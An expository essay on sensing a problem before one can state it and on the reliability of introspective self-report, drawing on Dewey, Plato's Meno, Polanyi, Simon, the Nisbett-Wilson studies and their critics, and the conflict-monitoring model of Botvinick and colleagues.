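# Sensing a Problem One Cannot Yet State: Introspection and the Limits of Self-Report

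## Sensing a problem before being able to say what it is

People often sense that something is wrong with an argument, a plan or a calculation before they can say what. Philosophers have puzzled over this since Plato. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. It also bears on introspection, the way people learn about their own minds, because people who have sensed a problem will usually explain how they sensed it, and their explanation may be false.

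Suppose a manager reads a memo of eight short claims about a project team and feels that something in it is off. Claim 3 is that the company hired everyone on the team before June. Claim 7 is that two members finished their first month in early August, which means they started in early July. If people on this team start work soon after being hired, the two claims cannot both be true. The manager has the feeling but has not yet worked any of this out.

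Getting from that feeling to a full explanation takes several separate achievements, and she can have some without the others. Detection is registering that something is wrong or missing, whether or not one can say what. Localization is finding which items the problem lies between, here claims 3 and 7. She might get that far and keep glancing from one line to the other without seeing why they don't fit. Identification is knowing what the problem is, here that a July start contradicts a hiring date before June. Articulation is stating the problem in words that someone else could check. To do that, she has to supply the assumption about start dates that the writer left out. The writer may reply that two people signed contracts in May and started in July, which would resolve the contradiction.

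A colleague may also ask how she noticed. She might answer that the word "August" made her think back to "June". Rereading the memo can't confirm this, because it is a claim about what went on in her head a minute ago. Even if she is right about the contradiction, she could be wrong about what drew her attention to it.

### Dewey's felt difficulty

The American philosopher John Dewey put the vague feeling at the start of reflective thinking. In *How We Think* (1910) he divided a complete act of thought into five steps: "a felt difficulty", "its location and definition", the suggestion of a possible solution, reasoning about its implications, and further observation or experiment that leads the thinker to accept or reject the solution. The first two steps often happen together, because the person feels the difficulty clearly enough to start on solutions at once. In other cases "an undefined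 uneasiness and shock may come first", and the person tries to find out what is the matter only later. Dewey's first step is detection, and his second combines localization and identification.

In one of Dewey's examples, a ferry passenger sees a long white pole with a gilded ball at its tip and takes it for a flagpole. But the pole is nearly horizontal, it has no pulley or cord, and the boat has two other staffs for flags. Dewey points out that these features are consistent with one another and conflict only because they suggest different conclusions to the observer. The conflict ends when the passenger thinks of a purpose that fits all of them, which is to show the pilot which way the boat is pointing. Similarly, a reader of the memo finds no conflict with claim 3 unless they work out a start date from claim 7.

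Dewey also had a practical reason for separating sensing a problem from diagnosing it. A doctor who accepts the first disease that comes to mind cuts the inquiry short, and much of a doctor's skill lies in waiting until the nature of the trouble is clear. Dewey thought that when people take too little care to locate a difficulty, the solutions they propose are more or less random.

The book offers little evidence for a vague first stage, though. Dewey took his three cases almost verbatim from class papers, which the students wrote after they knew how things had turned out. None of the three accounts describes an undefined uneasiness. The ferry passenger can immediately list what is odd about the pole.

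Dewey returned to the point twenty years later in *Qualitative Thought* (1930), where he wrote that a person has a problem before she can state it, and that a hunch is a conclusion without a statement of the reasons for it. He resisted treating the hunch as an event inside the head. He argued that an angry person is aware of infuriating people and things, and becomes aware of "anger" only when she analyzes the experience later. Similarly, the manager would probably report that the memo is off, not that her mind is in doubt. This seems a fair description of the experience, but it doesn't explain what produces it, or why this memo produced it when the sound one she read before did not.

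### The puzzle in the *Meno*

If a person cannot say what she is looking for, it is not obvious how she can look for it. Plato's *Meno* contains the classic statement of this difficulty. Socrates questions Meno about virtue until Meno, who has made many speeches on the subject, can no longer say what it is. Meno then asks how Socrates will look for something when he knows nothing of its nature, which of the things he does not know he will look for, and how, if he happens to find it, he will know that it is the thing he did not know. Socrates recasts this as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire about what he knows, because he has no need to, or about what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

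Meno may have had something narrower in mind than problems in general. Ebrey (2014), in *Meno's Paradox in Context*, argues that Meno's challenge is about the kind of knowledge Socrates demanded earlier in the dialogue, which is based on explanatory definitions. On that reading, later writers developed the wider puzzle from Plato's narrower one.

Plato's answer is that learning is recollection. Socrates questions a slave boy who has never studied geometry, and after some wrong answers the boy comes to see that the square built on a given square's diagonal has twice its area. Socrates reasons that, since nobody told the boy this, he must be recovering what his soul knew before birth. In her teaching handout *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry*, the philosopher Sally Haslanger objects that the boy may have acquired the knowledge during the questioning, by reasoning about his own beliefs. Plato's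 answer also faces a threat of regress, because if the soul first learned geometry by inquiring into it, the paradox applies to that earlier inquiry too.

Most modern replies deny that a person must be either fully informed or fully ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the example of a spelling dictionary, which is useless both to a six-year-old who knows only a word's first letter and to a perfect speller. Most people are in between, knowing enough to recognize the right answer when they see it but not enough to produce it unaided. The manager is in this position. She cannot name the clash, but she would see it if someone pointed to claims 3 and 7, so she can look for it by checking the memo's claims against each other.

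This explains searching and recognition well, but it explains less about the moment before the search. The manager could check any memo in this way, and she has no reason to check this one except that it feels wrong. She also knows almost nothing about what she is looking for. The philosopher Ilhan Inan holds that a curious person always has some description of the unknown thing, such as "the planet perturbing the orbit of Uranus". Šuster (2016), in *Curiosity about Curiosity*, replies that one can always coin a description like "the explanation of this strange fact", but that this only names the problem. He compares it to opening an empty file. The manager's description, "whatever is wrong with this memo", is of this kind.

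### Polanyi's answer, and a mechanical rival

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought Meno's paradox showed that people know things, including important things, that they cannot tell. "To see a problem is to see something that is hidden", he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension*. He argued that if people could clearly state everything they know, Meno would be right and nobody could know a problem or look for its solution, yet people do find problems and solve them.

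In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) explains this by distinguishing focal awareness, which a person has of the thing she is attending to, from subsidiary awareness, which she has of the clues she relies on in attending to it. For example, people can recognize a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say which features they recognize it by. Polanyi also cites an experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, yet could not identify the syllables when questioned. Other psychologists disputed the result for years, though Polanyi reports that its chief critic had accepted it by 1960. On this account, the manager attends to the memo as a whole while relying on claims 3 and 7 as clues, and her sense that the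 memo is not coherent is what those clues jointly mean to her.

Polanyi (1957), in *Problem Solving*, writes that a perceived problem is a surmise and can be false, because the hidden thing may not exist. He compares looking for an unknown solution to trying to recall a forgotten name, when one can feel oneself getting closer without yet having it. He also repeats a remark by the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who said that he made more slips in calculation than his pupils but caught them sooner because the result "did not look right". His remark describes a highly practiced person noticing an error before locating it, although it is again a recollection and not a measurement.

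Polanyi's use of the *Meno* has not held up well. Michael Bradie argued in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that the paradox can be resolved without appealing to tacit knowing. The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon agreed in *The Meno Paradox* (1977), tracing the trouble to Polanyi's assumption that nobody who knows what she is looking for can still have a problem. But someone looking for a divisor of 8,051 other than 1 and 8,051 itself knows exactly what she wants and can test any candidate with one division, and she still has to find one. This counterexample defeats Polanyi's proof that tacit knowledge must exist, but it doesn't affect the examples of the face and the syllables, which have to be judged on evidence.

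In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) also traces problems to surprise, when an observation fails to match an expectation. As a student in 1935, he looked at how Milwaukee divided its recreation money between playground maintenance and activity leaders. From economic theory, he expected officials to balance the return on the last dollar spent on each. He found no sign that anyone thought of it that way, and the mismatch gave him a research problem that lasted fifty-two years. He adds that without his training in economics, the officials' behavior would have looked entirely natural. Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built the same idea into KEKADA, a computer program that simulates the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs. When a result departs from the program's prediction, it starts searching for an explanation.

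This account is more informative than Polanyi's because it gives a mechanism that one can build and run. Polanyi holds that tacit knowing proceeds by steps nobody can specify, which makes it hard to say when it should succeed or fail. But surprise of Simon's kind is tied to the observation that caused it. The program has a particular result to explain, and Simon knew that the budget puzzled him. The manager can't trace his unease to any particular line of the memo, and a conflict between a stored expectation and a contrary fact does not obviously explain why.

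### Introspection, and feelings about one's own thinking

When the colleague asks the manager how she noticed, he is asking her to report on her own mind. Philosophers disagree about which ways of doing this count as introspection, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three conditions that nearly all of them accept. The process must aim at knowledge of mental states or events, not of the outside world. The knowledge must be of one's own mind, and it must concern what is happening now or has only just happened. The manager meets all three conditions if she notices that she feels doubtful as she puts the memo down. If she works out a week later why she distrusted it, she fails the third, because she is reconstructing the episode from memory.

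Three further conditions are in dispute:

- **Directness.** The person does not infer her state from outward evidence, such as a frown she sees in a mirror.
- **Detection** (in a different sense from the one above). The judgment picks up a state that already existed and does not create it. If the colleague's question itself made the manager doubtful, her answer "I have doubts" would be true but would not reveal anything that had been there before.
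- **Effort.** Introspection takes a special act of reflection. Parts of the brain may monitor other parts all the time, and philosophers do not generally mean this when they talk of introspection.

Kammerer and Frankish (2023), in *What forms could introspective systems take?*, define introspection much more broadly, as any process "by which a cognitive system represents its own current mental states" in a way that lets the system use the information to control what it is doing. They chose this definition to cover animals, artificial intelligences and aliens as well as people. It does not require a special first-person method, so it includes someone who interprets herself with the same everyday psychology that she applies to others. It still excludes a scientist who learns about her own mind from brain images, because with present technology she would not usually get the information in time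 to act on it. The system also need not represent its state *as* a mental state, so the definition is compatible with Dewey's observation that unease seems to belong to the situation. The manager's thought "This memo is off" could carry information about her own thinking even though she takes it to be purely about the memo.

Whatever definition one prefers, it matters whether a report is about the product of thinking or the process. The product is the resulting judgment or feeling, and the process is the set of operations that produced it. The manager's unease is a product, and so is her later judgment that claims 3 and 7 conflict. Whatever made claim 3 influence her as she read claim 7 is part of the process. Even the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, the best-known skeptics about self-report, denied only that people have access to the processes. The boundary is not perfectly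 sharp, however. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people can report some intermediate steps, such as where their attention went during a visual search.

Feelings about one's own thinking also differ from beliefs about it. These metacognitive feelings include doubt, curiosity, and the sense of having made an error. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on metacognition, sorts them by when they occur. Curiosity comes before a mental task, feelings of incoherence and confusion come during it (some writers on reasoning recommend practicing noticing confusion), and a feeling of being right or wrong comes at the end. The feelings depend on cues that the mind selects unconsciously, such as how easily it is processing the material. If the manager instead believes "I am careless with dates, so I have probably missed something", she is applying a general view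 of herself and can give it as a reason, whereas she may have no reason to give if she only feels doubt.

Researchers disagree about whether the feeling alone amounts to metacognition. Some hold that uncertainty counts only when the thinker explicitly judges herself to be uncertain, and they explain the behavior of animals and infants as simple learning from reward. Others hold that a feeling can convey uncertainty without any such judgment. They cite a study in which 20-month-old children selectively turned to a caregiver for help when they could not remember where a toy was. Children do not talk about their mental states until their third year, so if this interpretation of the study is correct, they can sense that they lack something, and act on it, well before they can put it into words.

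The manager's case raises two questions. Why can she sense a problem before she can identify the two claims involved, see that they contradict each other, or put the problem into words? And once she can state the problem and explains how she noticed it, how much of that explanation should she or anyone else believe?

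## Whether people can report how their judgments are made

When the manager tells her colleague that the word "August" made her think back to "June", she is naming the cause of her own judgment, as people often do. People usually have an answer ready when asked why they disliked a film, but if asked how they came up with their mother's maiden name, they will probably reply that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have more to say about how they formed an opinion of a film, but can't observe that process any better than they can observe how they retrieved the name.

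### The case against self-report

Their article draws on a large and varied literature, but its core argument is short:

Premise 1: People often miss things that really influenced their judgments, and cite things that had no influence.

Premise 2: Their explanations closely match the guesses of outside observers who have only a description of the situation.

Premise 3: Observers cannot look inside another person's mind, so they must be working from general beliefs about what causes what.

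Conclusion: People explain their own judgments from the same general beliefs, and not by inspecting the process that produced them.

Nisbett and Wilson call these beliefs causal theories. Some are explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), and some are assumptions that everyone in a culture picks up. If a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people, they suspect that he has asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, and has consulted his memories only to check that the people he most dislikes weren't there.

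The conclusion does not imply that people's explanations are usually false. If a stranger hits someone, the victim will correctly say that this is why he dislikes the stranger. But an onlooker would give the same explanation, because the blow was easy to notice and is an obvious reason for dislike. To answer the argument, a critic therefore has to show that people know something about themselves that an onlooker doesn't, not just that they are often right.

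### Influences that people miss

In one of the article's experiments, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs. The researchers had chosen eight of the pairs to influence answers in a later task. For instance, they expected students who had learned "ocean-moon" to be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight pairs raised the share of students who gave the target word, on average from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all of the pairs, but they almost never mentioned the pairs in their explanations. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

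When the researchers asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness. For each target word, they estimated how many students the pair had influenced by subtracting the number who gave the word without learning the pair from the number who gave it after learning the pair. They divided the number of students who reported an influence by this estimate. The ratio ranged from 0% for some words to 244% for others, so for some words far more students reported an influence than had probably been influenced.

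The experiment cannot show that any one student's explanation is wrong. If 20% of students give the target word after learning the pair and 10% give it without learning the pair, then about half of those who gave it after learning the pair would have given it anyway. For them, "My mother uses it" may be the true explanation. The researchers know that the pairs affected the group, but they don't know which students were affected.

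Their experiment with stockings is harder to dismiss. Under the guise of a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers tend to hold off on the first things they see. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. In this experiment an individual's explanation can be clearly wrong, since anyone who praised the knit or weave of the chosen pair was praising something that all four pairs shared.

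Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. Once they were stuck, he casually set one of the cords swinging. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made it into a pendulum within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third of them reported using the swinging cord as a hint. Maier had given some people a useless hint beforehand, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that this hint had helped and that the swinging cord had played no part.

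The authors acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that the studies do not show that people could never report such processes accurately. Testing that would take different experiments, in which the researcher interrupts a process as it happens or warns people in advance to watch their own thinking. So the first premise holds in a modest form. People sometimes miss an influence and then confidently deny it, but nobody can tell from a set of hand-picked cases how often this happens in ordinary life.

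### The match with outside observers

The main evidence for the second premise is an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counselor in a crisis center, then rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed. The researchers varied five details between readers: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it praised her academic record, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. They measured each detail's effect on each rating by comparing readers who had the detail with readers who did not. They also asked the readers how much each detail had affected their judgments. Other women, the observers, never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect their own judgments.

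The readers' reports about intelligence correlated 0.94 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, but the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. The readers did poorly on the other ratings, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility, and the observers did no better or worse. The correlation between the readers' reports and the observers' guesses was between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the rating.

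The readers and the observers made the same mistakes, which suggests that their answers had a shared source. Agreement on correct answers would prove little, since two people can reach the truth by different routes. For example, a woman may remember deciding to take an umbrella, while her neighbor infers that she took one because it was raining. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five details, so a single odd detail could change it a lot, and a group average cannot show whether any particular reader understood herself.

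Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argue that the similarity between participants and observers is a confounded test of whether people have access to their own thinking. They also argue that much of the evidence does not hold up after allowing for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment from which participants can infer what the researcher expects of them.

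Nisbett and Wilson nevertheless drew a useful standard from this experiment. Psychologists had counted a person as aware of an influence if she reported it correctly. Nisbett and Wilson proposed counting her as aware only if her report was more accurate than that of an observer with a general description of the situation. This is a test for privileged access, meaning information about oneself that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks. Beating the observers shows that a person has information they don't, but merely equaling them doesn't show that she lacks it, because she may still be remembering what happened.

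### Early replies

Smith and Miller made the most basic objection in 1978. They argued that no result could falsify Nisbett and Wilson's position, and that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. This objection has some force. Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows a great deal about the *content* of her mind, including what she is attending to, feeling and intending. They also grant that this knowledge will sometimes let her explain her behavior better than an observer can, but deny that this amounts to access to the *process*. So if her explanation is only as good as an observer's, they can say she is applying a causal theory, and if it is better, they can say she is relying on content. It is hard to see what she could do to show that she had observed the process.

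Smith and Miller also concluded that the original statistical tests in the job-applicant experiment were inappropriate. When they reanalyzed it, they found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their mental processes. A later partial replication suggests that this access depends on what readers are doing. Beauvois and Cambon (1997), in *On-line vs. Memory-based orientations and self-report validity*, added a condition in which people read to memorize the material. As in the original, people who formed an impression as they read had no introspective access to what determined their judgments, but people who were memorizing did have some. A plausible reason is that someone who has only memorized a file must form a judgment when asked, from facts she has to call to mind.

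Several critics think the experiments ask people for information that even perfect introspection could not supply. The effect of position on the choice of stockings shows up only when one compares many shoppers' choices, and each shopper made just one. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, remarks that an experimenter who wants to "prove" that people lack self-insight could hardly do better than to deceive them and vary the crucial factor between groups. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking experiment, argues that the experiment concerns the causes of the shoppers' decision process, whereas introspection is supposed to reveal the process itself. On this view, a shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and liked the last one best, without knowing why she liked it best.

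In a later textbook, Nisbett and Lee Ross go further, arguing that nobody can observe one mental event influencing another because causal processes in general can only be inferred. In *Awareness of Unawareness*, Kozuch and Nichols (2011) find this an odd claim to make in a discussion of psychological evidence, since if causal processes are unobservable, no experiment is needed to show that people cannot observe them. They suggest a more modest, testable account in which people introspect the thoughts and feelings that occur while they decide, then infer which of these influenced the decision.

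These objections are fair, but they don't excuse the shoppers entirely. When the interviewers asked whether an item's position might have affected their choice, almost all of the shoppers said no, when they could have said that they didn't know.

In 1980, Peter White tried to refute Nisbett and Wilson outright. He proposed that people explain themselves more accurately when they can remember the events that made up the process. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyzed his data and reported a new experiment with 51 undergraduates, and found no support for the idea in either.

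### Which reports should be accurate

K. Anders Ericsson and the same Herbert Simon who wrote about the *Meno* gave the most constructive reply. They wanted a theory of how people produce verbal reports, much as a physicist who weighs things needs a theory of the balance. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) argues that people can report the information they attended to while working, because it passed through short-term memory. They can't report what never entered short-term memory, including the intermediate steps of recognizing something and the steps of a skill that practice has made automatic. If a researcher asks about these steps anyway, people infer an answer.

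The quality of a report also depends on when and how the question is asked. A researcher gets the best reports by having people think aloud as they work, or by asking immediately afterward what they remember of one particular attempt. In many of the experiments that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, the questioner did neither. In one, the questioner told a participant that he had accepted stronger electric shocks than most people and asked him why. This wording encourages speculation. It also requires him to compare himself with people he never met, and he cannot find the answer in his memory because that comparison was never part of his thinking.

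Under the right conditions, reports can fit behavior very closely. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people sorted cards and gave their reason each time, and the reason matched the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. They also cite experiments similar to the one with "ocean-moon", in which people learned word lists faster because of associations from earlier lists. Early researchers asked about this informally and concluded that the associations worked unconsciously. Later researchers showed people each item again and asked what had come to mind when they saw it, and a majority reported using at least one of the linking words. Fewer did so after ten extra rounds of practice, as expected if the process was becoming automatic.

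Even Maier's result looks different on this account. Everyone who described reaching the pendulum solution in more than one step also reported the hint, and the people who did not remember the hint had reached the solution all at once.

However, this part of the reply involves some guesswork. The disputed experiments were not designed to find out what people had attended to, and Ericsson and Simon admit that they can only speculate until someone runs experiments designed for this. They also agree with their opponents that people who are asked a vague question some time after the event will often answer with a theory.

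### Checking reports against fitted models

Nisbett and Wilson knew of some evidence that was awkward for their skepticism about self-report. In studies of complex judgments, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave each piece of information, and their statements corresponded at least somewhat with the weights researchers calculated from their decisions. Nisbett and Wilson replied that these professionals had learned in training how to weigh such information and were just reciting the rules. They called for controls to test whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicts his decisions any better than his beliefs about what stockbrokers generally do.

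Almost fifty years later, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a test with a control of this kind. Of the 1,144 participants, 723 made choices and 421 acted as observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options, using a table that listed nine attributes of each. In two of the studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Choosers had to wait seven seconds before each choice. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report on it.

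The researchers then worked backward from each person's choices. In the textbook model of such decisions, a person gives each attribute a weight *w* according to how much she cares about it, and the value of an option with attribute scores *x* is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

In the textbook method, the greater the difference in value between two options, the more likely a person is to choose the better one. But people also take shortcuts. They may go by one attribute alone, treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or consider only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. Some of these shortcuts can be combined, so there were six possible methods, including the textbook one. For each person, the researchers calculated which method and weights best accounted for their 100 choices. When tested on simulated choosers, the procedure recovered the weights almost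 perfectly and identified the right shortcuts in more than 80% of cases.

Only about 40% of the real choosers used the textbook method. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they sometimes compared people's reports with the wrong model and probably underestimated people's self-awareness.

After making their choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and how well each shortcut described what they had done.

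| | Homes (same choices for everyone) | Homes (new choices for each person) | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Observers' mean correlation | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |

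People were clearly better at reporting which factors mattered to them than at reporting how they had combined those factors. Between 35% and 47% of participants identified their whole method correctly, well above the one in six expected from random guessing, but more than half got some part of it wrong.

Around half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, so they only had to name it to report their weights accurately. Leaving them out lowers the correlations for weights only slightly. The researchers also checked whether participants were getting credit just for knowing which attributes they had ignored. When they counted only each person's three most important attributes, the correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes but fell to 0.42 for films.

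Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, which was too low. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average of 0.32. But the experts' prediction that 36% of people would name their whole method was almost exactly right.

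Individual accuracy varied widely around these averages, from near-perfect to worse than chance. None of the many traits the researchers measured, including reasoning ability and how insightful people considered themselves, reliably predicted who would be accurate. So a person's belief that she has good insight into her own choices is a poor guide to whether she does. In their surveys, Kozuch and Nichols found that people do not think they can introspect everything in their minds, but they overestimate their access, particularly to their decisions.

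### What beating the observers shows

This accuracy would not count as awareness by Nisbett and Wilson's standard if an outsider could match it. Anyone could guess that size matters to a chooser, because most people care about the size of a home. The chooser herself might also infer that size matters to her from noticing that she kept picking the larger home, and a stranger who saw her choices could infer the same.

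Morris and colleagues therefore paired each observer with an earlier chooser. The observer saw the same pairs of options, learned after seven seconds which one the chooser had picked, and clicked on it. At the end, the observer answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. The setup favored the observers in some ways. They knew from the start what they would have to report and, unlike the choosers, earned more money for being accurate. They also had much more information than the observers in the job-applicant experiment, who had only short descriptions.

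The choosers were still more accurate than the observers. Their reported weights correlated with the fitted ones 27% more strongly than the observers' did for homes and 78% more strongly for films. Their advantage in naming the whole method was smaller, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. These results are good evidence that the choosers had information the observers lacked, and they contradict the prediction that people explain their own judgments no better than observers do.

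This result is weaker evidence that the choosers inspected the process. They could have drawn on memories of earlier decisions, or on beliefs about themselves such as "I would really hate a small home". The researchers looked for signs of this and found none. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who resembled their chooser demographically were no better at judging how that person chose. But these checks are indirect, and the researchers say they can't rule out the possibility.

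There is also a simpler explanation. Someone who decides early on to go by size and ignore the kitchen knows her own intention and which rows of the table she has been reading. Nisbett and Wilson always accepted that people know such things, and would have called this knowledge of content. But in a choice like this one, knowing what she attended to and what she was trying to do is most of what there is to know about how she chose. So the dispute is largely about the word "process", and the skeptical claim is much less startling than it first seemed.

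### Listed attributes and hidden influences

The two sets of findings conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them, because the studies tested different abilities. In the 2025 experiments, a table named every attribute that was supposed to influence the choice. People had time to think and 100 chances to settle into a policy, and they were then asked about those same attributes. The shoppers made one quick choice, and they were influenced by something none of them regarded as a reason for preferring a pair of stockings.

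A person could easily do well on one test and badly on the other. Someone choosing between homes might know exactly how much she cared about the kitchen but not know that she slightly favored whichever home was on the right. Morris and colleagues could not have detected this, because they shuffled the positions of the homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. That is sensible when measuring weights, but it means they never asked about the kind of influence that the shoppers missed. They do propose an experiment that would test for it. Researchers already know that subtle visual cues can change how people choose between such options, so they could add these cues and see whether people can report what changed.

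The speed of a judgment also affects whether people can report how they made it. Morris and colleagues doubt that people can introspect on the detailed process by which evidence for one option builds up until they choose it. A comparison that takes a fraction of a second may consist of little besides this process, and it may produce a result, such as a preference or a feeling of unease, without any intermediate step that a person could remember.

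The manager could have found the problem in her memo in either way. If she checked each date against the others, she can say so, and her colleague has good reason to believe her. But her unease came while she was reading, before she had deliberately compared any dates. She may have consciously thought of "June" when she reached "August", and if so, she could have reported it had he asked her at once. By the time he asks, she knows that claims 3 and 7 conflict, and anyone who knew this would give the explanation "August made me think back to June". Her colleague could have come up with it by reading the two claims, so hearing it from her gives him little evidence that she remembers it happening.

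## Why noticing a clash is easier than finding it

If the clash between claims 3 and 7 caused the manager's unease, then her mind responded to the clash without her knowing which claims were involved. A theory psychologists developed for much simpler tasks shows how this could happen. According to the theory, the mind continuously measures how much its processes are interfering with one another, and this measure can be high whatever those processes are about.

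### A measure of conflict

In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) noted that existing theories of attention explained what happens when a person concentrates harder, but not how the mind determines that it needs to. Without such an explanation, they wrote, control remains "a sort of homunculus" that simply knows when to step in. They proposed that the mind monitors itself for conflict, which they defined as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations.

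One of their examples is the Stroop task, in which a person sees a color word and has to name the color of the ink. People are slower when the word "red" appears in green ink than when it appears in red ink, because they read the word automatically and this interferes with naming the color. A computer model of the task works as follows:

1. The ink color and the word each activate units in their own pathway. Another unit represents the instruction to name the color, and it strengthens the color pathway.
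2. Both pathways feed into a pair of response units, one for saying "red" and one for saying "green". These two units inhibit each other.
3. When "red" appears in red ink, both pathways activate the same response unit. When "red" appears in green ink, the word activates one response unit and the ink activates the other.
4. A separate conflict unit receives input from the response units and computes how much conflict there is between them at that moment.
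5. The amount of conflict affects how active the instruction unit will be on the next trial, so that high conflict leads to a stronger focus on the ink.

To compute the conflict, one multiplies the activations of each pair of incompatible responses, weights the product by how strongly the two inhibit each other, and adds up the results:

conflict = Σ sᵢⱼ aᵢ aⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two responses, sᵢⱼ is the strength of the inhibition between them, and the sum includes each incompatible pair once. Botvinick and colleagues took this measure from John Hopfield, who had defined it as the energy of a neural network.

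Suppose two responses inhibit each other with strength 1. If their activations are 0.6 and 0.4, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If only one is active, the conflict is zero, however active it is. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had argued that a measure of conflict should rise with the activation and number of the competitors, and should be highest when they are equally active. This measure meets all three conditions. For example, equal activations of 0.5 give a conflict of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 0.09.

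But activations of 0.3 and 0.8 also give 0.24, as do endless other combinations, so someone who has only that number can't tell which activations produced it. If there were only two responses, she would at least know which ones were in conflict. With three, she wouldn't know even that, because the 0.24 could come from any of the three pairs or be spread across them.

The number is still useful, because a rule like "slow down when conflict is high" works without any information about the source of the conflict. Botvinick and colleagues also modeled a simple two-choice task, in which high conflict on one trial makes both responses less ready on the next. The model then responds more slowly and makes fewer errors, as people do after a mistake. Similarly, the manager can sensibly reread the memo before signing it, even though she does not know what is wrong with it.

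Applying the model to her case is a stretch, however. Botvinick and colleagues measured conflict only between responses, although they left open whether the mind also monitors it at other levels. The network's designers also built in its inhibitory links, because they knew that the responses were incompatible. The manager had no such link between claims 3 and 7 before she read the memo. For the model to apply, reading claim 7 would have to suggest to her that the company hired two people around July, and this idea would have to compete with "before June" from claim 3. If that happened quickly and outside her awareness, the model would explain why she had only a feeling, but the model is not evidence that it happened.

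### Counting what is missing

Suppose a report contains 100 claims, which form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, and exactly one pair conflicts. Twelve yes/no answers can distinguish at most 2¹² = 4,096 possibilities, and thirteen can distinguish 8,192. No method can therefore guarantee finding the pair with fewer than 13 answers, though a lucky guess might find it at once. An alarm that is either on or off supplies only one answer. When it is on, it shows that the report contains a conflict but leaves all 4,950 pairs as candidates. The manager's memo has only eight claims, but they form 28 pairs, and it takes five answers to single out one of them.

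A network like Botvinick's can produce the alarm without checking the pairs one by one, because all the inhibitory links act at the same time and the conflict unit only has to add up the resulting products. The individual products show which pair is responsible, but adding them up loses that information. To get it back, the manager has to search through the claims deliberately, and she can compare only a few at a time.

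Even after she finds the pair, she will know only that the two claims can't both be true. She will still have to find out which is false.

### Claims that conflict only as a group

A set of claims can be inconsistent even when any two of them are compatible. For example, "P", "if P then Q" and "not Q" cannot all be true. But the first two can both be true if Q is true, the first and third if the conditional is false, and the second and third if P is false. A reader who checked the claims two at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

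The manager's memo contains a conflict of this kind, because claims 3 and 7 clash only when combined with her own unstated assumption about start dates. She could therefore find both claims and still see no contradiction.

Larger groups also make the search longer. Among 100 claims there are 161,700 groups of three, and identifying one of them takes up to 18 yes/no answers. If the conflict could involve any number of claims, finding it could take 100 answers, as many as asking whether each claim is part of the problem.

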